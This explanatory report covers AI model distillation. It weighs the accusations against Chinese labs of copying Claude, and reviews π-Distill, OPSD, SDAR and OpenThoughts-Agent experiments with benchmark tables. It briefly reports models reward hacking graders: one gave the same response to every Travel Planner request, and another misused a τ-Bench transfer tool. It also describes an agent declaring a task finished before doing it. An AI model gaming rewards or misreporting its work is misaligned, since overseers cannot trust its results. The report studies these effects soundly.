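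Zhipu's work on cybersecurity shows how a copier can get tasks, trajectories and grades from different sources. According to Anthropic, Zhipu's researchers used public datasets of software vulnerabilities to make capture-the-flag challenges, which require breaking into a deliberately weak system to find a hidden piece of text. They then had the best model from one of Anthropic's American competitors solve the challenges, and used Claude Opus 4.6 mainly to grade its responses.

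Xiaomi saved its customers' coding sessions with its MiMo models and replayed them through Claude to produce data for both SFT and RL. These sessions are valuable because they contain realistic requests, and Lambert considers good prompts, especially ones with carefully designed environments, often the hardest part to get. But a session includes only the files and outputs that came up in it, not the customer's whole repository or a test of whether the work succeeded. Xiaomi had Claude reconstruct the developers' environments from the transcripts, so Claude presumably had to invent whatever was missing. Xiaomi also had Claude judge the quality of some answers.

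A model's outputs supply infrastructure less directly than they supply the other inputs, but a coding model can write the software for it. Anthropic says that Alibaba used Claude to help develop its internal infrastructure for building models, and that SenseTime had Claude write a distillation pipeline. Any paying customer can get this kind of help with ordinary engineering. To stop this, a provider would have to distinguish a programmer building a test suite for a product from one building a grader for RL, and the code could look much the same.

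### Washington's accusations and the replies

The US government made similar accusations. In July Michael Kratsios, director of the White House Office of Science and Technology Policy, said the government had information that Moonshot distilled Fable, Anthropic's most powerful generally available model, to develop Kimi K3 (SiliconANGLE, *Senior White House official accuses Moonshot AI*, 2026). On September 8 the National Security Agency, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the FBI issued a joint advisory that named DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.ai.

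The agencies called distillation the core of these companies' development strategy, "not merely a supplement", according to CyberScoop's *Feds accuse China of ‘systematic’ distillation of U.S. AI models*. According to the NSA's summary in Intelligence Community News' *NSA, FBI, and CISA warn of China-based AI distillation campaigns*, they also argued that distillation lets Chinese models keep closing the gap without the research and computing costs of a frontier model.

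SecureWorld's *U.S. Agencies Call Out China's Industrial-Scale Distillation of Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that the advisory also lists agentic skills among the targets of DeepSeek, Alibaba and StepFun. The agencies also accused MiniMax of extracting RL data, according to The Next Web's *US intelligence advisory names six Chinese AI firms*. "RL data" could mean tasks, scores or trajectories, which would save a copier very different amounts of work.

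TechInformed reported that none of the three laboratories accused in February had publicly responded to the allegations by the time it published, and none of the six named in September responded to The Next Web.

In July, China's commerce ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models, while arguing that distillation is widespread in both countries. *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter’s Question*, a translation by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, describes this as the first direct government response to the accusation about Kimi K3. In September the ministry called the new claims groundless and promised countermeasures if Washington acted on them, as Chen and Li (2026) report in *China dismisses US AI distillation claims, vows countermeasures*. A foreign ministry spokesperson attributed China's progress to "high-level technological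 self-reliance and strength", according to ABC News' *China hits back at US claims of 'malicious' AI distillation* (2026).

### How much the outputs contributed

Large-scale collection would not by itself prove that the outputs made much difference to the finished models. Anthropic says that the Chinese laboratories' rapid advances depend "in significant part" on capabilities extracted from American models. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason Chinese models have narrowed the gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' operations disputed this, calling distillation only one factor alongside advances in engineering, algorithms, data and model design.

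Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures, job advertisements and government documents for *China taps US AI models to train homegrown rivals* (2026), carried by AsiaOne. Its examples show that the practice is common in China, but they mostly concern modest projects. In one from 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University selected about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1 and turned them into 10,750 bilingual examples for training a Qwen model. In the example closest to agentic work, from February 2026, researchers from the same university and the food-delivery company Meituan had GPT-4o write plans for coordinating several agents on programming problems, then used the plans to help train a smaller model. Neither project offers much evidence of how a laboratory like Moonshot trains its best model.

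Lambert disagrees with the official because RL trains a model on its own rollouts. Interconnects notes that generating these rollouts takes most of the compute in RL, and Claude's trajectories cannot replace them. Claude could grade the rollouts, but Lambert argues that Chinese laboratories could not afford to use a model as expensive as Fable for this, and that the improvement would not be very large because graders in RL are messy.

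In his account, distillation matters mainly in SFT and late pretraining, where it seeds reasoning behaviour. A laboratory then produces and filters more data and refines the model with extensive RL. As RL has grown, imitation has contributed a smaller share of final performance. Newer recipes also add steps between the teacher's outputs and the finished model.

Lambert applies this to GLM-5.2 and Kimi K3. He writes that an initial SFT set from a frontier model would still leave "a ton of work" before a model came near the performance of either. Such a set resembles the remedy for the cold start. Lambert is an outsider inferring what such models require from open research and his own work, and he does not claim to know what Zhipu or Moonshot did.

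A training step that contributes little to final performance can still be necessary. Suppose a model solves 0.01% of a set of tasks, SFT on Claude's trajectories raises that to 2%, and RL then raises it to 50%. Imitation contributed only about 2 of the 50 points, but without it RL might have had almost nothing to reward. Lambert could therefore be right about the share while the official is right that the outputs made the difference. Whether they did depends on what the laboratory would have used instead.

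A copier without access to Claude might have had good alternatives. Lambert reports that the teams behind the open projects OpenThoughts and Olmo found it very hard to update their recipes to use the strongest models as teachers, and that the best teacher is often a smaller, unexpected one. If an open-weight model can provide the seed data, cutting off Claude hinders a copier little. But Interconnects also says that a laboratory without a full training pipeline for some skill can gain a great deal by quickly distilling the leading model, and that in early 2026 no other model quite matched Claude Opus 4.6's all-round agentic ability. Lambert expected that lead to fade within months.

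The timing of releases also weakens some of the government's claims. According to SecureWorld, the agencies say that DeepSeek's campaign fed the training of V3 and R1, and that its targets included GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. Those two models came out months after the first versions of V3 and R1, so they could only have contributed to later updates. Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16, 2026, about five weeks after Fable 5 became generally available. Lambert concludes from the timeline that Fable 5 probably had no impact on K3 as a teacher. Five weeks could be enough for a late round of fine-tuning, but hardly enough for Fable's outputs to shape the whole model. Anthropic's September description of Moonshot's activity mentions Opus but not Fable.

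Sources also disagree about whether a copier can overtake its teacher. US Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said that because Chinese companies distill American models they "can never get ahead of us", ABC News reported. Interconnects gives a counterexample. Claude Sonnet was for a time Anthropic's flagship, ahead of the larger Opus, and Lambert attributes much of this to good internal distillation from versions of Opus. The example shows that a distilled model can surpass its teacher, but a rival with an account would find this harder than Anthropic did, because Anthropic had access to its own environments and to every detail of the teacher.

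### Evidence that would separate the two accounts

The most direct test would be an ablation in which a laboratory fine-tunes three copies of one base model, one on Claude's trajectories, one on an open-weight model's and one on neither. All three would then go through the same RL in the same environments. If distillation from American models is the main cause of the narrowing gap, the copy trained on Claude's outputs should finish well ahead. If Lambert is right, RL should remove most of that copy's early lead, at least for skills that the base model already partly has.

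Anthropic may have some of the relevant data. In its September report, it mentions internal research in which distillation gave significant gains in agentic work, coding and reasoning, using fewer exchanges than the campaigns collected. Anthropic gives no scores and does not say whether RL followed the distillation or whether another teacher model would have worked as well. Publishing those details would be more useful than publishing another count of exchanges.

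On an index from Epoch AI that combines more than 50 benchmarks, the gap between the best American and Chinese models shrank from roughly 26 points in September 2023 to 3 in January 2025, then grew to about 9 by November 2025. SCSP read these values off a chart and warns that they can't be used to separate China's own progress from gains due to distillation. The gap widened during the first year of the campaigns that the US agencies describe, which is some evidence against distillation being the main force closing it. But the gap might have widened further without the campaigns.

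Anthropic's new safeguards could provide a natural experiment. If Claude's outputs were essential, the affected laboratories' next models should fall further behind. In October the company said early results showed that distillers were getting 90% to 99% less data, and that the reasoning tokens they extracted through its platform had fallen by a factor of 10 to 100. EconoTimes' *U.S. Agencies Accuse Six Chinese AI Firms of Model Distillation* reports these figures and notes that none of the disclosures quantify distillation's role in China's wider AI sector.

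Established skills such as ordinary software engineering would be the best test of the two accounts. Both predict slower progress in new fields, since Lambert agrees that distillation helps a laboratory enter one. For coding, where open-weight teachers and public tasks are plentiful, Lambert's account predicts little change, while the US official's predicts a clear slowdown.

The result could take months to appear, and other changes will make it harder to interpret. The laboratories keep the outputs they have already collected, and they can turn to other American models. Washington also announced tighter restrictions on China's access to advanced chips in November, AsiaOne reported. Comparing laboratories would be more useful than comparing countries, because a chip rule affects all the laboratories, while the safeguards should do the most harm to those that relied most on Claude.

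## The π-Distill experiment on learning from actions alone

Closed models hide their reasoning, so a student fine-tuned on their trajectories learns which actions the expert took, such as looking up an order, but not how it decided to take them. DeepSeek tried to fill this gap by having Claude reconstruct the reasoning. In *Privileged Information Distillation for Language Models* (2026), Penaloza, Vattikonda and colleagues at ServiceNow, the Montreal institute Mila and several universities instead used the expert's actions as hints and let the student work out its own reasoning.

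Such hints are privileged information, meaning information that a model has during training but not in use. The difficulty is to train a model with hints so that it still performs well without them.

The expert in the experiment was DeepSeek-V3.1, an open-weight model with visible reasoning. Penaloza and colleagues withheld that reasoning from their own methods but gave it to a baseline, which allowed a direct comparison. However, the experiment only simulates copying a closed model, and open projects have had trouble learning from the strongest models for other reasons too.

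### From trajectories to hints

Suppose a customer writes to a shop to cancel an order placed by mistake. The expert finds the customer's account by email address, retrieves the order, asks for confirmation and cancels it. The researchers turned successful trajectories like this one into three kinds of hint:

- the full tool calls, including details such as the order number
- the names of the tools only
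- a short summary of the trajectory, written by the model in training.

They collected 15,885 successful trajectories for the shop tasks but built the hints from only the shortest one for each task. This gave them hints for 300 of the 500 training tasks, and they used ordinary RL on the rest.

Their main method, π-Distill, then repeats four steps:

1. The model attempts a task several times with the hint in its prompt, writing its own reasoning before each action. The environment carries out the actions and the grader scores each attempt.
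2. The algorithm compares the scores within the group, as in GRPO.
3. It updates the model with the hint in the prompt (the teacher) to make the better attempts more likely.
4. It updates the model without the hint (the student) on the same attempts.

The teacher and the student are one set of weights with two different prompts, so each update affects both.

### The training objective

The objective is a weighted sum of a teacher part and a student part:

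J = α · J_teacher + (1 − α) · J_student

J_teacher = E[R(o, s)] − β · KL(π_T(o | s, I) ‖ π_S(o | s))

J_student = E[(π_S(o | s) / π_T(o | s, I)) · R(o, s)] − β · KL(π_T(o | s, I) ‖ π_S(o | s))

Here, s is the task and everything that has happened so far, I is the hint, o is the reasoning and actions the model writes, and R is the reward. π_T and π_S are the probabilities that the teacher and the student assign to o. Both averages E are over the teacher's attempts, and the ratio in the student part corrects for the student not having made them.

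KL is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how much two probability distributions differ, and β sets how heavily that difference is penalised. The teacher part treats the student as fixed, so the penalty keeps the teacher close to what the student might do. Without the penalty, a teacher with the order number in its hint could cancel the order without asking for the number, which is no use to a student that doesn't have it. The student part treats the teacher as fixed and pulls the student towards it. Setting α to 1 trains only the teacher, 0 only the student, and 0.5 both equally.

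The paper's second method, On-Policy Self-Distillation (OPSD), lets the student make the attempts without a hint:

J_OPSD = E[R(o, s)] − β · KL(π_S(o | s) ‖ π_T(o | s, I))

The teacher only supplies the probability it would have given each token the student wrote, and takes no actions itself. The student therefore gets detailed feedback on the situations it gets into. But OPSD does less to solve the cold start problem, because the hints don't directly help the student reach a first success.

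### Scores with and without the expert's reasoning

Penaloza and colleagues trained models on two benchmarks. τ-Bench retail simulates customer service for an online shop and has 115 held-out test tasks. In Travel Planner, the model must produce itineraries that satisfy a budget and other constraints. It has 45 training tasks and 180 test tasks. The table gives success rates for two open-weight models, Qwen3-4B and Qwen3-8B, which have 4 and 8 billion parameters.

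| Training | Uses the expert's reasoning | Travel Planner, 4B | Retail, 4B | Travel Planner, 8B | Retail, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | No | 17.6% | 5.0% | 23.6% | 3.4% |
| SFT on actions | No | 20.8% | 15.2% | 29.8% | 12.8% |
| RL | No | 25.1% | 15.2% | 27.5% | 23.9% |
| SFT on actions, then RL | No | 23.3% | 17.6% | 31.3% | 23.5% |
| SFT with reasoning, then RL | Yes | 26.4% | 23.3% | 32.3% | 29.1% |
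| OPSD | No | 29.8% | 23.1% | 37.5% | 27.3% |
| π-Distill, α = 0.5 | No | 33.8% | 22.6% | 41.1% | 30.6% |
| π-Distill, best α | No | 33.8% | 25.3% | 44.1% | 31.1% |

The standard recipe is SFT followed by RL. On the retail tasks, leaving out the expert's reasoning lowered that recipe's score by almost 6 points with either model. With the 8B model, SFT on actions followed by RL did no better than RL alone. So hidden reasoning is an obstacle to a copier who follows the standard recipe.

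π-Distill removed that obstacle in these tests. With the 8B model it beat the recipe that had the full reasoning by about 12 points on Travel Planner. Its 2-point lead on retail is only about two test tasks, and the recipe's own score varied by about as much between runs. The α = 0.5 row is the fairer comparison, since choosing the best of three settings gives π-Distill extra chances. The reported scores are also each run's peak on the held-out tasks, which probably flatters every trained model.

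DeepSeek-V3.1 scored 45.0% on Travel Planner and 51.3% on retail customer service. The best 8B student nearly matched it on Travel Planner but closed less than 60% of the gap on retail.

The smaller model seems to need the expert's reasoning more. When the researchers moved the trained models to seven question-answering tests with a search tool, the standard recipe with full reasoning did best at 4B, but OPSD and two of the three π-Distill settings beat it at 8B. They trained no model above 8 billion parameters, so it is unknown whether the advantage keeps growing with model size.

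*Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) likewise found for mathematics that hiding a model's reasoning protects it less once the copier adds RL.

### Where the hints fail

A third model, R1-Distill-Llama-8B, solved none of the tasks on either benchmark, even with hints. Penaloza and colleagues first fine-tuned it on the expert's trajectories with the full reasoning included, which raised it to 15.2% on retail. Fine-tuning on the actions alone gave 0.7%. π-Distill then improved the model trained with reasoning to between 17.7% and 18.6%. For this model, the method therefore depended on initial fine-tuning with the expert's reasoning, so it did not solve the problem of hidden reasoning.

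Each setting of α also has a weakness. Training only the teacher failed on retail when the hints were bare tool names. The teacher and the student quickly became almost identical, the teacher learned to ignore the hints, and the result was worse than plain RL. Training only the student failed when the hints initially made the model worse, as some did for the 8B model on Travel Planner, because nothing taught the model to use them. Training both was the most reliable and came last in only one of 16 comparisons.

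More detailed hints usually helped OPSD, but on retail the full tool calls gave the 8B model its worst OPSD result. These calls shifted the teacher's probabilities so far from the student's that the penalty hindered learning. The researchers observed these patterns across their runs without varying one factor at a time, so the explanations are tentative.

### Self-distillation over many turns

Lu, Yao and colleagues (2026) later found, in *Self-Distilled Agentic Reinforcement Learning*, that OPSD can make an agent worse. When they trained a Qwen2.5-3B student only to match the teacher, with no reward term, its accuracy on search questions fell from 31.7% to zero. They attribute this to errors that accumulate over turns. Once the student's actions no longer fit the hint, the teacher's probabilities become a poor guide to what the student should do next.

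Their remedy, SDAR, keeps RL as the main objective and adds self-distillation with a weight of 0.01. It also scales the distillation for each token by a gate between 0 and 1:

g = σ(5Δ), where Δ = log π_T(token) − log π_S(token)

σ is the logistic function, 1/(1 + e^(−x)). If the hint doubles a token's probability, the gate is about 0.97, and if the hint halves it, about 0.03. The student therefore learns mainly from tokens that the hint supports. Low probabilities count for little, because they may only mean that the hint was irrelevant or that the model misused it.

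On ALFWorld, a text game about household chores, SDAR raised Qwen2.5-3B's success rate from 75.0% with plain RL to 84.4%. Lu and colleagues also tried RL plus ungated self-distillation, the closest match to the π-Distill paper's OPSD. It reached 81.2% with that model but only 32.0% with the smaller Qwen3-1.7B, compared with 46.1% for plain RL.

The hints in these tests were general advice from a library of skills. *Multi-Turn Agent Self-Distillation with Compressed Hindsight* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports a test closer to copying, in which the teacher saw another model's complete successful run. This version, which also had no reward term, lowered success on τ-Bench retail from 27.2% to 22.5%, because the teacher favoured actions that matched the demonstration even where they didn't suit the student's conversation. Replacing the demonstration with short comments on what went wrong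 at each turn raised success to 34.9%, slightly above plain RL.

SDAR's gate has not reliably fixed the problem. In *From Self-Distillation to Self-Practice*, Su, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested it on AppWorld, where agents write code to operate simulated apps. Qwen3-8B averaged 12.3 across eight success measures before training, 25.6 after plain RL, 6.9 after SDAR and 5.3 after reward-free OPSD. SDAR and OPSD also left the model worse than before training on SWE-bench Verified, which tests code repair.

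In one of the paper's examples of this problem, an OPSD-trained agent had learned the brisk style of a model given a hint about which data to use. Without the hint, it queried the wrong data, declared the task finished before computing anything, and submitted a variable it had never assigned.

Su and colleagues got better results when they used hints only to produce attempts. When the model fails most attempts at a task, their method adds a short instruction to the prompt, samples new attempts and applies ordinary RL with the instruction still in the prompt. This raised the AppWorld average to 27.4. The method resembles π-Distill with α = 1, which also relies on shared weights to transfer the skill to the model without hints. Neither they nor the other critics of OPSD included π-Distill in their main comparisons, so their results don't refute it.

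The evidence on OPSD remains mixed. In *Predicting Privileged Information Effectiveness for On-Policy Self-Distillation*, Zou, Penaloza and colleagues (2026) improved a 4B model on AppWorld with a reward-free version of OPSD. They used different models, different hints and a different form of penalty from Su and colleagues. They also reported each run's best stretch of checkpoints, which can conceal a later collapse.

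The comparison of hints helps show how much secrecy protects a closed model from being copied. Customers can see the environment's responses as well as the model's actions, and hints that added those responses consistently helped the ordinary instruction-following models on two of three benchmarks. Adding the expert's reasoning helped less reliably, and on those two benchmarks it hurt a model that already reasons at length.

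### What a copier needs to use the method

π-Distill gets around hidden reasoning for someone who already has environments and graders. Its reward comes from a grader, and each new attempt needs an environment that responds to whatever the model does. The settings that Penaloza and colleagues list imply up to 64,000 scored attempts in one retail run, about four times the number of trajectories they collected from the expert. They also needed a grader before training began, to pick out the expert's successful trajectories.

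They got the tasks and graders free from public benchmarks. At the usual vendor prices, 500 tasks would cost $100,000 to $1 million.

Reward-free OPSD needs no grader during training, but the student still has to act in an environment, and this version repeatedly performed worse than the untrained model. A copier with no environment would need to learn from a fixed set of trajectories. Penaloza and colleagues tried this early on by training the model to infer reasoning that would explain the expert's recorded actions, but the method was hard to tune and failed on tasks with many turns. One group's failure doesn't show that the approach is impossible, but for now such a copier can only use SFT on the actions. This still raised the 8B model's score on retail from 3.4% to 12.8%, about half of what RL achieved.

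Another of their experiments suggests why having one's own environment is so useful. They trained a teacher with hints, then fine-tuned a student on the teacher's successful attempts. This student did worse than one fine-tuned on the expert's trajectories with full reasoning. The student did better when they used RL for the second stage, so that it also learned from the teacher's failures. A copier needs its own environment and grader to get scored failures like these.

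Even the free graders had problems that more expert trajectories would not have fixed. The researchers removed a tool for transferring customers to a human agent from τ-Bench because it consistently led to reward hacking. On Travel Planner, scores rose steadily while the model learned to give the same response to every request, because calling one planning tool in a certain way reliably earned a high score. The original grader checked the hard constraints only after a plan had met all the easy ones. The researchers rewrote it to check each hard constraint as soon as the plan met the corresponding easy one.

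## OpenThoughts-Agent and what matters when agents learn from trajectories

Penaloza and colleagues compared training methods while keeping the expert's trajectories fixed. In the OpenThoughts-Agent project, researchers at Stanford, UC Berkeley and more than 20 other institutions mostly did the reverse, keeping the method fixed and varying the data in over 100 controlled experiments. Raoof, Zhuang and colleagues published the results in June 2026 in *Data Recipes for Agentic Models*, along with the datasets, code and models. Few developers disclose this much, even those that release their models' weights. The DeepSeek-V4 paper, for example, has more than 50 pages on the model and its training, but only two paragraphs on the training data.

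### The six stages

In each experiment in the main series, the researchers collected 10,000 trajectories from a teacher model, fine-tuned the 8-billion-parameter model Qwen3-8B on them and tested the result. One fine-tuning run took about 160 GPU-hours. At the roughly $2 per GPU-hour that the developers of Confucius3-Math paid, a hundred runs would cost about $32,000, not counting the cost of the trajectories. Anyone who uses the published recipe avoids that expense.

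The usual teacher was a compressed version of GLM-4.7, an open-weight model from Zhipu. The researchers ran the teacher and the students in a harness that Harbor's *Terminus-2* documents. It gives a model a single tool, a terminal session to which the model sends keystrokes. They tested the students on three core benchmarks:

- 100 of the 500 bug repairs in SWE-bench Verified
- Terminal-Bench 2.0, which has 89 command-line tasks in fields such as software engineering, security and biology
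- OpenThoughts-TBLite, 100 easier tasks in the style of Terminal-Bench.

OpenThoughts-Agent tested the options at each of its pipeline's six stages separately and ranked them by average z-score. On each benchmark, an option's z-score is its score minus the mean score of all options, divided by the standard deviation of those scores. Averaging z-scores gives the benchmarks equal weight. The table shows plain averages, which are easier to read but depend more on SWE-bench, where scores varied most.

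| Stage | Options compared | Lowest and highest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Finding tasks | 95 sources | 2.0–18.8% |
| Mixing sources | The best 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 or 32 | 15.0–19.3% |
| Rewriting tasks | Six kinds of rewriting, or none | 12.3–15.6% |
| Filtering tasks | Four filters, or random selection | 14.1–17.4% |
| Choosing a teacher | Five models | 11.9–18.6% |
| Filtering trajectories | Three filters | 17.1–19.9% |

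The choice of tasks mattered most. On the SWE-bench subset, students trained on different sources scored from 0% to 32.3%. The best source was SWE-smith, a public collection of synthetic bugs in GitHub repositories. The worst was a set of operating-system tasks from an older dataset, and the student trained on it scored lower than Qwen3-8B did without training (5.3%).

SWE-smith's tasks closely resemble those in SWE-bench, which probably explains much of its lead there. On Terminal-Bench, the student scored only 6.4% with SWE-smith, compared with 10.9% with questions from Super User, a help forum for computer users. A forum about Tezos, a blockchain, ranked third overall, which few people would have predicted. The order of the top few sources means little because their scores are close and the ranking of 95 sources depends partly on luck, but luck can't explain the gap between the top and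 bottom sources.

Combining the best four sources lowered the SWE-bench score by about one point compared with using SWE-smith alone, but raised the Terminal-Bench score by almost four. Having a language model make the tasks harder or add constraints didn't reliably help. Selecting the tasks that drew the longest responses from GPT-5 raised the average by about 3 points over random selection. Raoof and colleagues treat response length as a sign of difficulty. But selecting the tasks with the shortest responses also beat random selection, by about 2 points, so difficulty can't be the whole explanation.

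None of this required graders, and the environments could be simple too. Every environment in the project's first release was a generic Ubuntu container, according to its launch post (OpenThoughts, 2025). The final recipe drops trajectories with fewer than five turns and keeps the rest without checking whether the teacher completed the task, much as Muennighoff and colleagues kept incorrect solutions in mathematics. Dropping the short trajectories helped even when the amount of training text was held at about 145 million tokens. The student trained on the longer trajectories averaged 18.0%, and the one trained on a random selection averaged 14.5%.

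### The strongest model was the weakest teacher

GPT-5.3-Codex performed best of the five teachers on these benchmarks, but its student did worst on all three.

| Teacher | SWE-bench subset | TBLite | Terminal-Bench 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.7 | 28.00% | 17.86% | 8.61% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 33.33% | 14.19% | 8.24% |
| GLM-5 | 33.00% | 14.30% | 7.50% |
| GLM-4.6 | 26.00% | 16.99% | 6.37% |
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 21.67% | 10.42% | 3.75% |

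GLM-4.7 ranked first by z-score, but Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 were about as good. All the teachers except Codex are open-weight models. On Terminal-Bench, the difference between GLM-4.7 and Codex is between four and five tasks out of 89, so consistency across benchmarks is better evidence than any one score. OpenThoughts had seen a similar pattern in 2025, when switching between GPT models did not improve the student but using GLM-4.6 as the teacher nearly doubled its score.

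Missing reasoning could explain this, since OpenAI hides its models' reasoning, while anyone running GLM or Kimi can record theirs. If the Codex trajectories lacked reasoning, the experiment compared incomplete trajectories with complete ones, and Codex might have been a good teacher if its reasoning had been included.

Raoof and colleagues do not say what the Codex trajectories contained, and the project's training records on the model-sharing site Hugging Face don't make this clear either. The record from the project's DCAgent account labels the Codex dataset "thinking_preprocessed". But DCAgent's *sft_c1_kimi_k2.5__Qwen3-8B* has the same label for the Kimi dataset, so the label probably refers to a processing step applied to both.

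The size of the gap is consistent with the explanation. The Codex student averaged about 6 points lower than GLM-4.7's student. Penaloza and colleagues, who also used Qwen3-8B, found that leaving out the expert's reasoning lowered their standard recipe's score on retail tasks by almost 6 points.

Other details fit it less well. Terminus-2 has the model write a short analysis and a plan before each batch of commands, so even a closed model's trajectories contain some explanation. The 8B students also trained in a format without separate thinking. One student trained on GLM-4.7's trajectories, including the reasoning, wrote only about 30 reasoning tokens out of more than 4,000 total tokens per SWE-bench attempt.

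Trajectory length is another possible cause. A stronger model may finish many tasks in fewer turns, and the filtering experiment showed that students learn less from short trajectories. Researchers could separate these explanations by removing the reasoning from GLM-4.7's trajectories and training a student on what remains.

The practical result is the same either way for a copier with a small student. Losing access to Codex would not have hurt this project, because models that anyone can download were better teachers.

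### More attempts or more tasks

The researchers next tried to expand the dataset from 10,000 trajectories to 100,000, first by having the teacher attempt the same tasks more often. This stopped helping at about 31,600 trajectories. Between there and 100,000, the SWE-bench score rose 3 points and the Terminal-Bench score fell 2, both within the margin of error. The collection had too few distinct tasks. The Tezos forum, for instance, had supplied only 997.

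OpenThoughts-Agent then used a language model to rewrite those 997 questions into more than 21,000 versions, without adding new underlying problems. With the rewritten questions, scores kept rising. A 32-billion-parameter student gained 7.7 points on the SWE-bench subset and 5.0 on Terminal-Bench when the training set grew from 31,600 to 100,000 trajectories. Rewriting had not helped at 10,000 trajectories, presumably because the smaller set already had enough variety.

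Adding real variety by drawing on the best 16 sources instead of the best four was less successful. It lowered the 32B student's scores on all three benchmarks, so the harm from the weaker sources outweighed the benefit of their variety.

A copier who only wants to imitate can therefore cheaply expand a small set of tasks by rewriting the questions. The rewritten questions have no graders, so they can't be used for RL as they are and don't replace the tasks that vendors sell for hundreds of dollars.

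### Three open recipes compared

Raoof and colleagues fine-tuned Qwen3-32B on the 100,000 trajectories to make their final model, OpenThinkerAgent-32B. They compared it with two other models also made by SFT on Qwen3-32B.

NVIDIA trained Nemotron-Terminal on trajectories of synthetic terminal tasks. In *On Data Engineering for Scaling LLM Terminal Capabilities* (2026), Pi, Lam and colleagues report that the 32B version scored 27.4% on Terminal-Bench 2.0. The 14B version scored 20.2%, slightly more than GPT-OSS, an open-weight OpenAI model with 120 billion parameters. The training raised Qwen3-32B's score on the benchmark's software engineering tasks from 5.0% to 31.7%. NVIDIA used similar material for a later model, adapting some terminal tasks from mathematics and coding questions it already had and generating the others with DeepSeek-V3.2 (*Nemotron 3 Ultra*, 2026).

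The other model is SERA, a coding agent from the research institute Ai2. Its training method, Soft Verified Generation, starts from randomly selected functions in a repository and accepts trajectories without fully verifying them with tests. A copier using this method needs a repository and a teacher model, but not a known bug with a matching hidden test suite.

*SERA* (2026), by Shen, Tormoen and colleagues, puts the total cost of data and training at $2,000 (40 GPU-days), which is what vendors charge for one task at the top of their usual range. The 32B model solved 49.5% of SWE-bench Verified with a 32,000-token context and 54.2% with 64,000 tokens. *SERA* estimates that its method matches SkyRL, which trained its agent by RL, at one twenty-sixth of the cost. Specialising the model in a single repository takes about 8,000 trajectories and $1,300.

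The next table gives scores from Raoof and colleagues' own tests. They ran each rival model in Terminus-2 and in the harness its developers preferred, and kept the better result.

| Model | SWE-bench Verified | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | MedAgentBench | Average of seven benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-32B, the shared base | 29.1% | 7.5% | 6.8% | 22.8% |
| SERA-32B | 49.4% | 9.7% | 15.6% | 28.1% |
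| Nemotron-Terminal-32B | 41.9% | 25.1% | 62.6% | 40.9% |
| OpenThinkerAgent-32B | 54.0% | 26.2% | 47.8% | 44.8% |
| GLM-4.7, teacher of OpenThinkerAgent | 63.9% | 32.7% | 55.4% | 55.7% |

Imitation alone, using public tasks and no graders, closed about two thirds of the average gap between Qwen3-32B and GLM-4.7. It closed more than 70% of the gap on SWE-bench Verified and Terminal-Bench, but only about 20% on Aider Polyglot, which tests code editing in six languages.

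SERA's low-cost training produced a narrow skill. It raised scores by 20 points on SWE-bench Verified but only about 2 on Terminal-Bench, although both involve working in a command line.

OpenThinkerAgent's lead over Nemotron-Terminal is less solid than the averages suggest. OpenThinkerAgent also led by an average of 2.8 points on the five of seven benchmarks that Raoof and colleagues kept out of their development work, but that lead comes entirely from one test of function calling. On the other four, which cover code editing, clinical records, general assistance and finance, Nemotron-Terminal averaged 37.6% and OpenThinkerAgent 37.0%. OpenThinkerAgent used fewer training examples, though, with 100,000 against Nemotron-Terminal's 264,000.

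### RL with and without a head start

Raoof and colleagues also ran RL on the 8B model, with a pass-or-fail reward. These runs test the cold start directly.

| Training of Qwen3-8B | SWE-bench subset | Terminal-Bench 2.0 | Average of three core benchmarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5.3% | 1.5% | 2.7% |
| RL only | 1.0% | 1.9% | 3.6% |
| Modest SFT | 23.7% | 6.7% | 15.1% |
| Modest SFT, then RL | 35.7% | 13.5% | 21.7% |

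RL alone achieved almost nothing, as the cold-start calculation predicts for a model that rarely succeeds. The researchers did the modest SFT on GLM-4.7's trajectories from SWE-smith tasks. After that, the model succeeded often enough for RL to work, and RL added 6.6 points.

SFT probably helped partly by making the model familiar with the harness. Qwen3-8B did especially badly in Terminus-2. In the harness that suited it best, it solved 13.7% of the same SWE-bench tasks without further training, so RL in that harness might have had some successes to reward from the start. Because GLM-4.7 is an open-weight model, overcoming this cold start did not require outputs from a closed lab.

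More imitation was a fair substitute for RL at this size. An 8B student trained on 100,000 trajectories averaged 27.4% over the seven benchmarks, while one given a modest amount of SFT followed by RL averaged 27.9%. Repeated RL runs differed by up to about 2 points, so the two are effectively tied. The imitation-only student did better on SWE-bench Verified (38.9% against 31.9%) and slightly worse on Terminal-Bench. Someone copying these capabilities without any graders could therefore have reached about the same level.

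### Simple tasks as RL environments

The most surprising result was that the best of eight sources of RL tasks, pymethods2test, consists of programming competition problems rewritten so that the model has to produce a single Python function. Solutions average about 20 lines, and a program generates the tests. The model never has to search a repository or edit several files, and all the tasks share one software setup.

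RL on these tasks produced the 21.7% average in the table above. The runner-up, R2E-Gym, which uses bugs in real repositories, produced 17.4%. Each of the other six sources left the model within about one point of its starting score. Those six included SWE-smith, the best source of tasks for SFT.

Graders for pymethods2test are almost as simple as those for mathematics, yet RL with them raised the model's score on real bug repairs by 12 points. This is evidence that simple environments can also teach agentic skill. Elaborate environments still played a part, because the model had first learned to work in repositories from trajectories recorded in SWE-smith's environments.

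RL seems to have improved the model's persistence more than its knowledge of how to fix bugs. On SWE-bench, the model made 31% more tool calls per attempt after RL. It solved 18 tasks it had failed before and failed only one it had solved. Its success rate rose from 19% to 33% across all attempts, including those that timed out or crashed, but fell from 65% to 54% among attempts that ran to completion. The share of attempts that finished must therefore have risen from about 29% to 61%. Raoof and colleagues think the additional finished attempts were mostly on harder tasks, which would explain the lower success rate among finished attempts.

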